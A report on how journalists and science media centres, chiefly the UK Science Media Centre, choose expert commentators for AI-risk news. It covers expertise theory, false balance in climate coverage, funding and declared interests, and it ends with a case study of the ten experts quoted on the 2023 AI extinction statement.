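# How Journalists and Press Offices Choose Experts to Comment on AI Risk

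## What expert-reaction journalism is

An expert reaction is a short comment from a specialist on a news event or a new study, which an intermediary gathers within hours and sends to reporters ready to quote. In a newspaper, it is usually a line some way down the story in which a professor who had no part in the research gives a view of it. That professor is a commentator, meaning someone a story quotes as an expert on events they did not bring about. "Source" is a broader term for everyone a story quotes or relies on, including the people who made the news.

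The best-known institution in expert-reaction journalism is Britain's Science Media Centre, a press office that collects comments for journalists from scientists at many institutions. It opened in 2002 in response to complaints made to a House of Lords committee around 2000, after a run of frightening front pages about the MMR vaccine and genetically modified crops. Witnesses told the committee that reporters heard plenty from campaigners and politicians but too little from scientists who knew the evidence. In a talk that the University of Oxford (2020) released as a podcast, Fiona Lethbridge, who works at the centre, said it had about 3,000 scientists among its contacts and produced some 300 roundups in a normal year. A roundup is a set of expert reactions to one story that the centre issues and archives together. Other countries have similar centres, including the New Zealand Science Media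 Centre (2021), which dates from 2008 and sends reporters similar emails.

These offices now also handle stories about AI risk, from laboratory findings about misbehaving models to warnings of existential risk. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

### One quote, from paper to print

Lethbridge described a case in which *The Lancet Respiratory Medicine* was about to publish a review of studies on e-cigarettes and quitting smoking. The journal told reporters in a press release that e-cigarettes were not helping smokers to quit. Journals send such releases under embargo, an agreement that nobody publishes before a set hour. This gives reporters time, often about a day, to call other experts.

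Staff at the centre receive the same releases. They look for papers on subjects that are already controversial or might alarm readers without good reason, such as e-cigarettes. From earlier conversations with scientists, they also suspected that the conclusion did not fit all the evidence, so they asked specialists to read the paper and send written comments. The replies were harsh. One scientist called the paper's publication a failure of peer review. Another judged the conclusions "at best tentative and at worst incorrect". A third, who had written some of the studies under review, objected that the reviewers had misread her results. The centre emailed the comments to its list of journalists, who may quote them freely. Three British newspapers ran the story. The *Guardian* put the word "contested" in its headline, and the *Mail* and the *Sun* used the quotes lower down. One journalist wrote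 back to thank the scientists and said that the story would now get less space, or none.

Lethbridge chose this case as an example of success, and it may well be one. But before any reporter saw a quote, the staff had suspected a weakness, without yet asking anyone, and then decided who would read the paper. The person best placed to say that the review had misread a study was the woman who wrote that study, and her own work was at stake. Experts close to a subject often have competing interests, which is why centres ask commentators to report their ties.

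Reporters don't always get even a day's embargo. When news breaks without warning, they need somebody to comment the same afternoon. The Science Media Centre's *roundups & rapid reactions* page gives this as a reason for the centre's work, because when hurried journalists have no help, "availability can sometimes win out over expertise". But the centre's staff face the same time pressure. On a Saturday in mid-January 2020, they began collecting comments on a mystery illness in China, and newspapers printed them that day or the next.

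Staff at the UK Science Media Centre send comments out as soon as they have them because journalists asked for that, according to the centre's *FAQs from journalists* (2016). Reporters can use only what arrives before their deadline, so speed affects who sees the request, who feels able to judge a long report after skimming it, and whose comment arrives in time. People with a settled view probably have an advantage throughout, since they have the least to read before they can write. Much AI-risk news is breaking news. An open letter or a company announcement often gives outsiders no paper to check, and a specialist who answers within the hour is reacting mainly to a headline and to their existing views.

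### Three routes to a commentator

Reporters can get expert comments through a science media centre, a university press office, or their own contacts.

Science media centres have no scientists of their own to promote, which Lethbridge said sets her centre apart from other press offices. Their staff can search many universities for a suitable expert, and the centres keep a public archive of who commented, when and on what.

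A university press office works from a shorter list, the university's own academics, and part of its officers' job is to win coverage for their employer. They may know those academics well, including who explains things clearly, but when a story requires a specialism the university lacks, they call the available professor whose field is closest.

Reporters' own contacts are the hardest route to study because reporters rarely publish them. Journo Resources, a site with practical advice for journalists, points readers to databases, one of which lists more than 100,000 experts. It also passes on the practice of checking whom the first day's stories quoted and calling those people for a longer piece, and it recommends the Science Media Centre for this. One route can therefore lead to another. A specialist who replies quickly to a media centre may appear in a magazine feature weeks later, and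 three articles that quote the same professor may reflect a single choice.

### Five kinds of claim

Comments from any of these routes can contain very different kinds of statement, which this report sorts into five claim types. The examples below are invented.

| Claim type | Invented example | Training or evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Present systems | "This model can already find and exploit flaws in ordinary office software." | Tests on that model, or the skill to judge someone else's tests: machine learning, computer security |
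| Future systems | "Within ten years, AI systems will be able to escape human control." | An explicit argument from trends and from how developers train models, and a good record of past forecasts |
| Present social harm | "Automated screening is turning away qualified job applicants today." | Field data on the people affected: sociology, labour economics, law |
| Other people's motives | "The companies talk about extinction to keep regulators busy." | Documents, interviews and a record of conduct, such as historians and investigative reporters use |
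| Policy | "Governments should license the largest training runs." | Knowledge of how similar rules have worked, plus a judgement about values that no field can supply |

A single emailed paragraph can include several of these. A computer scientist may begin with what a model did, drawing on years of work, and end with why its maker announced the result that week, drawing only on a general impression. The newspaper prints the same job title whichever claim it quotes, and the last sentence is often more quotable. It therefore makes more sense to check expertise claim by claim than person by person.

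### Expertise and trespassing

Two pieces of theory help with that check. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) tries to define expertise without relying on certificates. Collins and Evans, sociologists who study scientists at work, started from their own position as visitors to other people's laboratories. A visitor arrives with no expertise but may, with effort, gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the specialists and analyse what they do. Contributory expertise is enough to add to the field itself. Referred expertise comes from having contributed to a neighbouring field. For example, the manager of a large physics project may never have built the detector, but knows from experience what building one involves.

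Collins and Evans argue that scientists working outside their own specialisms have nothing special to offer a technical decision and belong with other citizens. Some people without formal qualifications, however, are experts. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, local sheep farmers knew things about grazing and rainwater that the government's scientists needed but were reluctant to hear. A centre that recruits from respected institutions and peer-reviewed journals, as the UK one does, would not have listed these farmers.

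Collins and Evans observe that scientists at the centre of a dispute hear every counter-argument and are slow to become certain, while colleagues one step away, who read summaries of it, become certain sooner. If that holds for AI, a reporter who wants a firm, clear quote for a roundup will tend to get it from someone whose work is slightly outside the subject.

When such a person speaks too confidently, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), he defines this as passing judgement on a question in a field where one lacks competence, after earning competence in another. The standard example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Trespassers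 may argue that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that evidence from their own field already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences are rarely justified.

The argument that skills carry over between fields matters most for AI, because people come to it from so many neighbouring fields. In one experiment Ballantyne cites, historians and high-school students worked through conflicting documents about the first battle of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other places and periods, then the students. Historical skill carried over to unfamiliar places and periods, but only in part. By that measure, a computer-security researcher is close to their own field when commenting on AI agents that attack networks, but far from it when commenting on unemployment.

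Ballantyne advises would-be trespassers to acquire the missing expertise or to give confident answers only to narrower questions. He also allows conditional answers, of the form "if the other field is right about this, then that follows." An emailed comment could easily take that form, but the "if" would probably be lost in a cut to twenty words.

### A subject with no home discipline

All this assumes that each claim belongs to a field. One objection is that AI risk has no single home discipline, so a strict match of field to claim may be impossible. Whether advanced AI could escape human control depends on how engineers train the systems, how secure the computers are, what companies and armies choose to do with them, and how governments respond. No one has contributory expertise in all of these, so a strict rule against trespassing outside one's field would leave journalists with nobody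 to quote.

Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, meaning that answering them well takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. He suspects that most important questions are like this, and concludes that people should work on them with others and with less confidence. Collins and Evans make a similar point about global warming. They class it as a "reflexive historical science", in which the system is too complicated to model accurately and the outcome depends partly on what people decide to do. In such a science, they argue, knowledge of politics and regulation counts as technical expertise. AI risk seems to fit the description at least as well as global warming does.

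Others doubt that the boundary should count for much. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, a critic asks who gets to decide who is a trespasser, a fair question when insiders have reasons to keep others out. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can defend their trespassing more often than most philosophers allow, but say they also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer.

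The objection is strong for claims about future systems and about policy, but much weaker for the other three types. People who can interpret tests can judge what a particular model did in a particular test, and a claim about a company's motives needs evidence about the company, whatever else is uncertain. Even for the hybrid questions, an intermediary can help by filling a roundup with people from different fields. For its first coronavirus briefings, the UK centre deliberately assembled panels with one person for modelling and others for virology, clinical science and global health. Such a panel might cover a question that no single member could. For AI, it is fair to ask whether each commentator has expertise in at least one of the fields a claim needs, and whether the group covers the rest.

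### Frame, balance and false balance

The choice of commentators also affects what a story seems to be about and how divided the experts seem to be. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a story puts first, such as business, danger or ethics. The term owes much to the political scientist Robert Entman, who wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." to promote a certain view of the problem, its causes or its remedy (reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). A reporter who calls a security researcher about a new model will probably get a different story than one who calls an investor.

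In Entman's account, balance means giving the legitimate spokespeople for each side of a dispute roughly equal attention. Reporters like it partly because few of them have the time or training to check a scientific claim, and quoting both sides spares them from having to. False balance results when they give opposing views equal space although the evidence, or the weight of expert opinion, is unequal.

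The classic measurement comes from climate reporting. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) is a content analysis, a study that codes a set of texts by fixed rules and counts the results. The Boykoffs sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming they found in four leading American newspapers, among them the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, between 1988 and 2002. Of these 636, 340 dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming. In 52.65 per cent of the 340, the reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that it was and to the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35.29 per cent presented both sides but stressed the human contribution. The Boykoffs thought this second group was closest to the science, which they judged by the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body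 that assesses climate research.

They also coded what the newspapers wrote about remedies and found that 78.20 per cent of 367 articles were balanced between cautious or voluntary steps and urgent or compulsory ones. This figure is weaker evidence of false balance than the first. In Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blogger accepted that coverage of the science had a false-balance problem but objected that the Boykoffs had conflated scientific findings with what people ought to do. The objection is sound. Climate scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether a government should compel cuts depends partly on what people are willing to give up, and a newspaper that airs both sides of that argument has not obviously misled anyone. In the table's terms, giving both sides equal space can be false balance on a factual claim and fair reporting on a policy claim, even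 within the same article.

The main figure from 2004 is also out of date, though many people went on citing the findings as current. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), including Maxwell Boykoff, who co-wrote the 2004 study, updated them in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*. They coded 4,856 items published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspaper titles in five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that addressed the causes of climate change, 90 per cent represented the science accurately and 150, under 6 per cent, showed false balance. The later sample includes letters and editorials as well as news, but the gap between the two studies' results is too wide for that alone to explain.

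Both teams could count false balance only because they had an outside statement of what climate scientists thought. Someone coding AI stories for false balance needs a similar statement for each type of claim, since researchers may largely agree about what a model did in a test but disagree about what its successors will do. When they disagree, giving two opposed commentators equal space may accurately reflect the field.

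## How science media centres say they choose experts

Whether a roundup shows how divided a field is depends on which experts a science media centre asks and which of them answer. Several centres have published their rules for choosing whom to ask. The oldest rules were written in London by people thinking about vaccines and genetically modified (GM) crops.

### From a Lords report to seven centres

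The House of Lords committee that heard the complaints about science coverage issued its report, *Science and Society*, in 2000. The UK centre opened in April 2002 as a division of the Royal Institution, a London charity that promotes science, and became a separate charity in 2011, according to the Science Media Centre's *Report and financial statements* (2025). Fiona Fox, its founding chief executive, said in a Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism podcast (2022) that her remit was to improve the science that reached the public through the media. She and her colleagues took a year or two to work out how. Editors would not take instructions from a small charity, so the centre's staff looked for what she calls "pinch points", where reporters need something that scientists can supply.

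They settled on three services: comments on breaking news, comments on papers still under embargo, and press briefings where several scientists answer questions. In the year to March 2025, a staff of about ten sent out 332 sets of comments and ran 51 briefings. Topics included AI, bird flu and weight-loss drugs. On AI, the staff gathered comments on the launch of the Chinese model DeepSeek and held a briefing on deepfakes and election misinformation.

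Other countries copied the model. Australia opened a centre in 2005, Canada and New Zealand in 2008 and Germany in 2015. Spain and Taiwan followed. The Australian centre's *about us* page lists seven independent centres in all. An Irish pilot began in June 2024, with a press manager in Dublin who reported to Fox. The centres form an informal network with shared principles, but each writes its own rules.

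### From keyword to quote

Fox described how the centre responded to a radio report that a Chinese scientist had edited the genomes of two babies. Staff search the centre's database of experts by keyword to get a list of 30 to 50 specialists, then ask all of them to drop everything and react. The first few replies arrive within an hour. In this case, reporters got about a dozen quotes to paste into their stories, nearly all condemning the experiment. Fox said reporters could then safely write that the scientific community had condemned it.

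That is an inference about a whole profession from a dozen volunteers. It was sound here because hardly any specialist would have defended the experiment. It is much weaker when specialists disagree, and staff with an hour to respond may not know whether they do.

The keywords used to search the database also affect which experts are contacted. The database now holds 3,500 experts, according to the Science Media Centre's *staff* page, and the press manager who handles engineering stories has a degree in artificial intelligence, so somebody in the office knows the field's subdivisions. But a warning about existential risk from AI could reasonably go to experts in machine learning, computer security, ethics or disaster planning. Searching for each of these would return a different group, quite possibly with a different average opinion.

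Fox said that during the pandemic, reporters emailed to ask for a scientist who would support the government, or one who would condemn it. Staff always refused and put an open question to the relevant specialists instead. An editor therefore can't ask the centre for an alarmed or dismissive expert on AI, but can still use only the quote that suits the story. In *Knowhow bei wissenschaftlicher Expertise*, a talk for press officers and journalists, Marleen Halbach Theile (2026), head of the German centre's editorial team, cited research suggesting that this temptation is common, since in half of cases journalists had settled the frame of a story before they contacted an expert.

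### The rules side by side

The table compares the UK centre's FAQs for journalists with the New Zealand Science Media Centre's *Expert selection policy*, Science Media Center Germany's *Our experts* and SMC Spain's *Why it is important for scientific sources to declare conflicts of interest* (2022).

| Centre | Whom staff look for | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK (Science Media Centre) | Experts at respected institutions who publish in peer-reviewed journals, have a track record in their specialism, and are willing and able to talk to the media | No choosing by point of view; no search for a counter opinion; scientific experts only |
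| New Zealand (New Zealand Science Media Centre) | People with relevant peer-reviewed publications, professional experience and current activity in the field, who can respond in time | No choosing by stance; no preference for spokespeople over subject experts; no unsolicited comments; an advisory group rules on disputed experts |
| Germany (Science Media Center Germany) | Researchers with relevant publications and a good reputation among peers; no fixed checklist | German speakers, or researchers working in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, wherever possible |
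| Spain (SMC Spain) | Experts from across the scientific community, whether at a university, a scientific institution or a company | A request to every expert to declare interests before commenting |

The Australian centre relies more on the discretion of its staff, who have full editorial control and can consult an advisory panel of scientists and journalists.

The German centre's rules draw the most on theory. Its editors search publication databases, look at whom other researchers cite, and use Collins and Evans's typology of expertise. They ask whether a candidate regularly deals with other researchers in the field and whether those researchers take the candidate's claims seriously. By March 2022 they had identified more than 3,000 experts, were in contact with 2,300 and worked regularly with 1,000, about a third of those identified.

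A dispute from 2013 suggests how much can depend on decisions like New Zealand's ban on unsolicited comments. The centre there sent out harsh comments by two Australian scientists on a paper about the risks of a new type of GM crop. When scientists who thought well of the paper wrote in, the centre declined to publish their letters, and its director explained that he did not want a "back and forth between rival scientists". It published one of the letters after a newspaper obtained a copy. This account comes from *New Zealand Science Media Centre exposed for censorship* (2013) by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, which drew on reporting in the Christchurch paper *The Press*. GMWatch also alleged that one of the two critics had an undeclared link to the crop developer DuPont.

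The director reasonably worried that if a centre issued every letter, whoever organised the most letters would dominate its roundups. On AI, where open letters are a favourite tactic, someone would do this. But staff had picked the first two commentators, so refusing to add others afterwards left readers with only the staff's selection.

### What counts as mainstream

The UK centre describes its remit as reflecting "the views of mainstream science". Its staff recruit people for their expertise, so they expect any valid split within the mainstream to appear in their output without special effort. They don't seek balance from outside the scientific community.

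This was a good rule for climate change, because seeking out a sceptic for every roundup would have reproduced the false balance that the Boykoffs found in American newspapers. For AI risk, the rule works only if a handful of replies will reveal a split among experts and staff can tell which views fall outside the mainstream.

The first can miss a fairly common view by chance. Suppose a quarter of the relevant researchers hold some view about future AI systems, and five researchers, drawn at random, reply to the centre's email. There is about a 24 per cent chance that none of the five holds that view. With twelve replies, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Replies are also not a random draw, since people with settled opinions can write faster. Staff could partly correct for this, without choosing anybody by opinion, by telling reporters how many specialists they had asked and how many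 had answered, but none of the rules in the table requires this.

The second assumption is harder to check. The German centre's list of questions includes whether a claim is still firmly anchored in science and whether fellow researchers take the claimant seriously. The idea that AI might cause human extinction can do badly on the first question but well on the second. Nobody has observed anything of the kind, yet some of the most cited researchers in machine learning signed a statement warning of it in May 2023. The UK centre issued a roundup on that statement. Anyone who decides whether such a claim is mainstream is already taking a position in the dispute.

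### Company researchers and independent safety groups

The UK and Spanish centres both say they want reporters to hear from the whole mainstream scientific community, including industry, so their stated policies don't rule out experts who work at AI companies. The peer-review requirement is harder to meet. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, which press officers presumably accept, since reading "peer-reviewed journals" literally would exclude much of the field. But company researchers also release many findings as reports on their employers' websites, and the independent groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities often publish reports on their own sites.

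These may be the only outsiders, or near-outsiders, who know from experience how such tests work. A professor with forty papers on image recognition meets the written criteria more easily, but would often have less to offer on what a particular model did in a particular test. Halbach Theile teaches that relevant publications are a rule of thumb for expertise and lists exceptions: small fields, early-career researchers, groups who cite one another to inflate their standing, and journals that publish anything for a fee. AI risk is still a fairly small field, and young researchers do much of the work, so at least the first two exceptions apply.

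In practice, the UK centre has been more flexible than its criteria suggest. *UK's Science Media Centre lambasted for pushing corporate science* (Tatalović, 2014) describes an analysis by David Miller, then a sociologist at the University of Bath, who used the centre's website and freedom of information requests. Miller defined scientists as people with a PhD who worked at a research institution or a leading learned society. He found that about 20 of the 100 experts the centre quoted most did not meet this definition, and were lobbyists for industry groups or those groups' chief executives. He asked why, if the centre quoted lobbyists, it did not quote Greenpeace's too.

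Fox replied that the overwhelming majority of the people in the database were research scientists. She said the centre also aimed to give the scientific community a voice, and that some people in senior posts spoke for that community without having a research background. She added that staff would be very unlikely to ask them about a new study.

Miller's strict definition would exclude an engineer without a doctorate who had built the AI system in question. But Fox's reply does not answer Miller's question. If a trade body's chief executive may speak for plant scientists, then the policy director of an AI company, or the head of a charity that warns about AI, might speak for AI researchers on the same grounds. Staff would have to decide which of these people did speak for researchers, and publication records would not help.

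### Scientists on a question of policy

In its FAQs, the UK centre also responds to a complaint that its panels are too narrow. It says it puts forward only scientific experts, even when a debate is wider than science, because reporters can find other kinds elsewhere. In 2024–25 the centre broadened its pool of scientific experts by meeting with social science organisations and starting to recruit social scientists for several topics, including AI. This should improve the match between speaker and subject for claims about present social harm, such as job losses or biased screening of applicants.

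Policy claims differ because they rest partly on values. The UK has a precedent in the argument over hybrid embryos, which combine human and animal material and which some scientists wanted for stem-cell research. The argument began with a press conference at the centre in January 2006. The government announced a ban that December, scientists and funding bodies campaigned against it, and MPs eventually voted to allow the research. *UK National Newspaper Coverage of Hybrid Embryos*, a content analysis by Williams, Gajevic and colleagues at Cardiff University, covered the national press from 2006 to 2008. Of the sources quoted, 53 per cent favoured allowing the embryos and 34 per cent were opposed. Scientists in favour were the largest group, at 27 per cent of all quoted sources, while religious opponents made up 14 per cent. Science and health correspondents, the centre's main clients, were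 more likely than other reporters to quote supporters.

The Cardiff team did not measure how much of this the centre caused. Scientists with a cause and a good story might have won the coverage anyway, and opponents had no comparable body to coordinate them. The split of 53 to 34 was also not obviously unfair. But Parliament was largely deciding whether such embryos were ethically acceptable, a question on which scientists have no special authority. Andy Williams, the lead researcher, later criticised the centre for presenting its briefings as neutral explanation when they were, in his view, one-sided public relations.

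An AI roundup can also slide from science into policy without anybody campaigning, as when staff vet a computer scientist on how models behave and the scientist's comment ends with a call to halt training. The New Zealand centre's 2026 Q&A on a call to slow AI was itself about policy. According to the FAQs, reporters who need someone to set out the competing values should go elsewhere, but on a tight deadline they may not.

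### Who pays

The UK centre's income in 2024–25 was £774,832, mostly from donations. According to the Science Media Centre's *funding* page, the centre has more than 100 funders, including universities, research charities, companies, government bodies and publishers. No donor may give more than 5 per cent of the previous year's income, a ceiling of £40,000 in 2024–25. The centre exempts the Wellcome Trust, a large medical-research foundation, and UK Research and Innovation, which combines the contributions of several public research councils. Funders get no say in which stories the staff cover or whom they call. Australia's centre has a looser limit of 10 per cent of operating costs per sponsor, according to the AusSMC's *current supporters* page.

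A cap on each donor does little if many donors want the same thing. The *Science Media Centre* entry on Powerbase, a wiki that tracks lobbying, reproduces an early version of this objection from a critic who put business's share of the funding at 70 per cent. The objection is fair in principle, and the donor list that the centre published in August 2026 allows a rough test of it for one industry. Nestlé, the drinks company Diageo and three food and drink trade associations are listed in bands that total about £21,000 to £45,000, or roughly 3 to 6 per cent of a year's income, which is about as much as one donor at the cap.

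Miller told Tatalović that he had found no evidence of the centre favouring a particular funder. He accused it instead of favouring certain corporate sectors, and said that well-funded subjects such as GM crops, stem cells and nuclear power crowded out public health. He also said that at least one funder believed it was paying for the centre to publicise its GM research. Fox answered that staff chose stories because they were controversial and in the headlines, whatever their commercial potential. Both may be right, since industries with a lot at stake also produce controversy. Around 2013, when journalists in the United States were considering a centre of their own, the columnist Colin Macilwain objected in Nature that the UK centre's sponsors included no campaign groups or trade unions. Fox attributed this to the founders' aim of matching the campaigners' skill at public relations.

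No leading AI developer is on the August 2026 list. The closest entries are the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and the Ellison Institute of Technology, whose founder's company, Oracle, sells computing power to AI developers. The Turing Institute gave less than £5,000 and the Ellison Institute gave between £10,000 and £20,000. So any commercial influence on AI stories is more likely to come through the commentators than through the centre's funding.

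### Declared interests and the ultra-processed food dispute

The UK Science Media Centre asks experts to declare their interests every time it requests a quote or invites them onto a panel. Its *register of interests policy* covers jobs, grants, advisory posts, close relationships, membership of lobbying organisations, and industry money even for unrelated research. Declaring is voluntary. Staff accept declarations on trust and query them only if they think something important is missing. If nothing arrives before the deadline, they send the quote out marked "no declaration received", which distinguishes it from a quote whose author declared no interests. Spain's centre uses similar labels for the two cases. In New Zealand, an expert who leaves out a significant conflict may have to answer to the advisory group.

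On 27 September 2023, five scientists spoke at a UK Science Media Centre briefing on ultra-processed foods. They accepted that heavy consumption is often associated with poor health, but argued that the category was crude and that researchers could not yet tell whether processing itself caused the harm. Some coverage was reassuring, and Ingredients Network's *Concerns over ultra-processed food guidance* (2023) summarised the message as "people need not worry too much". The *Guardian* then reported on its front page that three of the five had ties to companies that make such foods. All five had declared their interests and staff had passed the declarations to journalists, but the earlier news stories had left them out.

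Lethbridge, in *the public need good scientists to enter the fray*, defended the panel. She argued that industry links are normal in nutrition science, as they are in vaccine and pesticide research, and that dismissing people for ties they have openly declared will discourage good scientists from speaking. She said staff had put the panel together after asking for suggestions from nutrition scientists in the database, the Food Standards Agency, university departments and the Nutrition Society, among others. In those conversations, staff heard a wariness of "dogmatic claims" about ultra-processed food that was missing from the news, which convinced them that the subject deserved a briefing.

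Her defence answers any charge that the centre hid something, but it is less reassuring about how speakers were selected. By her account, staff did not choose speakers for their opinions. Yet they went ahead partly because they thought an opinion was going unheard, and they found speakers through the same people who had told them so, which is close to choosing speakers for that opinion. An AI briefing could come about in the same way if enough computer scientists told the centre that talk of extinction was drowning out sober research, or told it the reverse.

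The declarations failed at the last step, between reporters and readers. Scientists declare their interests to the centre, which passes them to reporters, but whether readers find out depends on a reporter writing a 500-word story. Fox said in 2014 that investigating and exposing significant conflicts of interest was mainly the job of journalists. That division of labour is defensible, but journalists are short of time, which is why the centre exists.

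For AI, a useful declaration would have to include shares in AI companies, free computing time, grants from foundations that support work on AI safety, and income from books and talks. The policy's broad headings cover most of these, but they have no obvious place for a public commitment that reporters would surely want to know about, such as having signed an open letter for or against the measure in the news.

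### How much newspapers reuse

How much the centre's choice of experts matters depends on how much of its material reaches print, which *Researching the UK Science Media Centre* (St Louis, 2017) measured most directly. Connie St Louis, who taught science journalism at City University London, searched national newspapers from 2011 and 2012 for the names of the centre's experts in the two weeks after each set of reactions. Newspapers had used 54 per cent of the sets. In 23 per cent of the stories that used them, the reporter quoted no independent source. When reporters did quote independent sources, 32 per cent of those sources disagreed with the centre's expert. Of the articles that covered the centre's briefings, 60 per cent had no independent source. St Louis told Tatalović that she would close the centre down.

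Her study was small, and a search by name misses stories that were dropped because of a critical comment. Fox's staff count it as a success when a weak study never makes the paper. The 32 per cent figure can't show how common disagreement was among scientists, because reporters often make the extra call to find someone who disagrees.

A larger study suggests that the centre's emails may be useful. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) compared research papers with 462 press releases from leading British universities in 2011 and the 668 news articles that followed, and did the same for a smaller Dutch sample. An article counted as exaggerated if it made a stronger causal claim than the paper, for instance by turning "linked to" into "causes". Only 7.5 per cent of the British articles had a fresh quote from an outside expert. Across both countries,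 the odds of exaggeration were 2.6 times higher in articles without such a quote.

The outside expert may not deserve all the credit, because a reporter with time to find one also has time to read the paper. Bossema and colleagues cite earlier research on independent commentators in health news, which found that a quarter lacked relevant academic or clinical expertise and a third of the comments involved a financial conflict of interest. A reporter can look up a medical commentator's clinical specialty, but there is often nothing equivalent to look up for someone who comments on AI risk.

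## The UK Science Media Centre on the extinction statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble, CAIS wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It kept the statement short in the hope of opening up discussion and letting experts see how many others shared the concern. A longer text with a scenario in it would presumably have lost some of the signatures.

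The notable signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) announcement of the statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and the people who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff had confirmed the signatures by email or through personal contact. No leader of Meta, another large AI developer, had signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) also reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed.

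The headline on the press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signed sentence makes a weaker claim, since a government can prioritize two risks without thinking they are equally large.

CAIS sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group included philosophers, physicists, the musician Grimes and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The signatories' expertise varied a good deal, and apparently so did their commitment. Two days after the statement came out, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he should learn not to sign group statements.

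As often happens with open letters, reporters had no paper to check. They had only a statement, signed by famous people, that combined a claim about future systems with a claim about policy. The UK centre's staff gathered comments from ten people.

### The ten commentators

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* lists each commentator's job title and full comment, followed by any declared interests. The table starts with the commentators who rejected the risk of extinction and ends with the one who took it most seriously.

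| Commentator and post | Field | Main claim | Claim type | View of extinction risk | Declared interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noel Sharkey, emeritus professor, University of Sheffield | AI and robotics | There is no existential threat and no evidence of one; biased systems already in use need regulating | Future systems; present social harm | Rejects | "No vested interests" |
| Mhairi Aitken, research fellow, Alan Turing Institute | Ethics | Superintelligent AI is a false story that draws attention away from technology companies | Other people's motives; future systems | Rejects | None |
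| Nello Cristianini, professor, University of Bath | AI | The statement's authors name no route to extinction and should supply one | Future systems | Doubts | Author of *The Shortcut* (2023), a book on machine intelligence |
| Carissa Véliz, associate professor, University of Oxford | Philosophy, AI ethics | Talk of extinction distracts from threats to democracy that some chief executives do not want to face | Other people's motives; present social harm | Doubts | No reply |
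| Christian Schroeder de Witt, postdoctoral research assistant, University of Oxford | AI | The real threat is abuse by incompetent or malicious users, not AI with the wrong goals | Present and future systems | Doubts | Building an alliance of cybersecurity and AI safety researchers |
| Maria Liakata, professor, Queen Mary University of London | Natural language processing | Extinction deserves discussion, but people's misuse of AI deserves the highest priority | Present social harm; policy | Accepts in part | "No conflicts" |
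| Tony Cohn, professor, University of Leeds | Automated reasoning | Language models cannot reliably make complex plans, but work on regulating stronger systems should start now | Present systems; policy | Accepts in part | Secondment to the Alan Turing Institute to evaluate common-sense reasoning in large AI models |
| Andrew Rogoyski, director of innovation and partnerships, Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI | Innovation and partnerships | The threat could be real, but may come as an economic shock or a flood of false information | Future systems | Accepts in part | None |
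| Oscar Mendez Maldonado, lecturer, University of Surrey | Robotics and AI | The signatories are warning about misuse; an AI takeover is unlikely with current technology | Present systems | Accepts in part | University posts, a seat on the British Machine Vision Association's executive committee, and public funding for farm robotics |
| Martyn Thomas, emeritus professor, Gresham College | IT | Nobody can prove that superintelligent systems could not eliminate humans, so it is prudent to treat them as a threat | Future systems | Takes seriously | No reply |

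Two commentators rejected the risk, three doubted it, four accepted part of it and one took it seriously. Some of these classifications are judgement calls. Schroeder de Witt never mentioned extinction and counts as a doubter only because he denied that misaligned goals were the real threat. Rogoyski forecast harm to society, which falls between two claim types.

Thomas, the only commentator who took the risk seriously, and Véliz, one of the three who questioned companies' motives, did not answer the centre's request for declarations of interest. Staff noted this at the foot of the page. The two may have had nothing to declare, but reporters learned nothing about their interests. None of the other eight declared shares in an AI company or money from one.

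None of the ten signed the statement, and their names are also missing from the much longer list of signatories that the Center for AI Safety published later. Some of their colleagues had signed by 31 May: Atoosa Kasirzadeh at the Turing Institute, Tony Prescott at Sheffield, Peter Cowling at Queen Mary, and Jakob Foerster and Michael Osborne at Oxford. At least four of the panel's eight institutions therefore had a signatory, and the roundup has no comment from any of these five.

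### Matching fields to claims

Cohn's field most closely fits his main claim, which was that language models could not "reliably construct complex plans" under real-world constraints. He works in automated reasoning, the branch of AI that tries to make machines draw valid conclusions, and was also on a project to evaluate how well large models handle common-sense reasoning. He had both the evidence and the skill to judge the claim, and reporters could see the source of both in his declaration.

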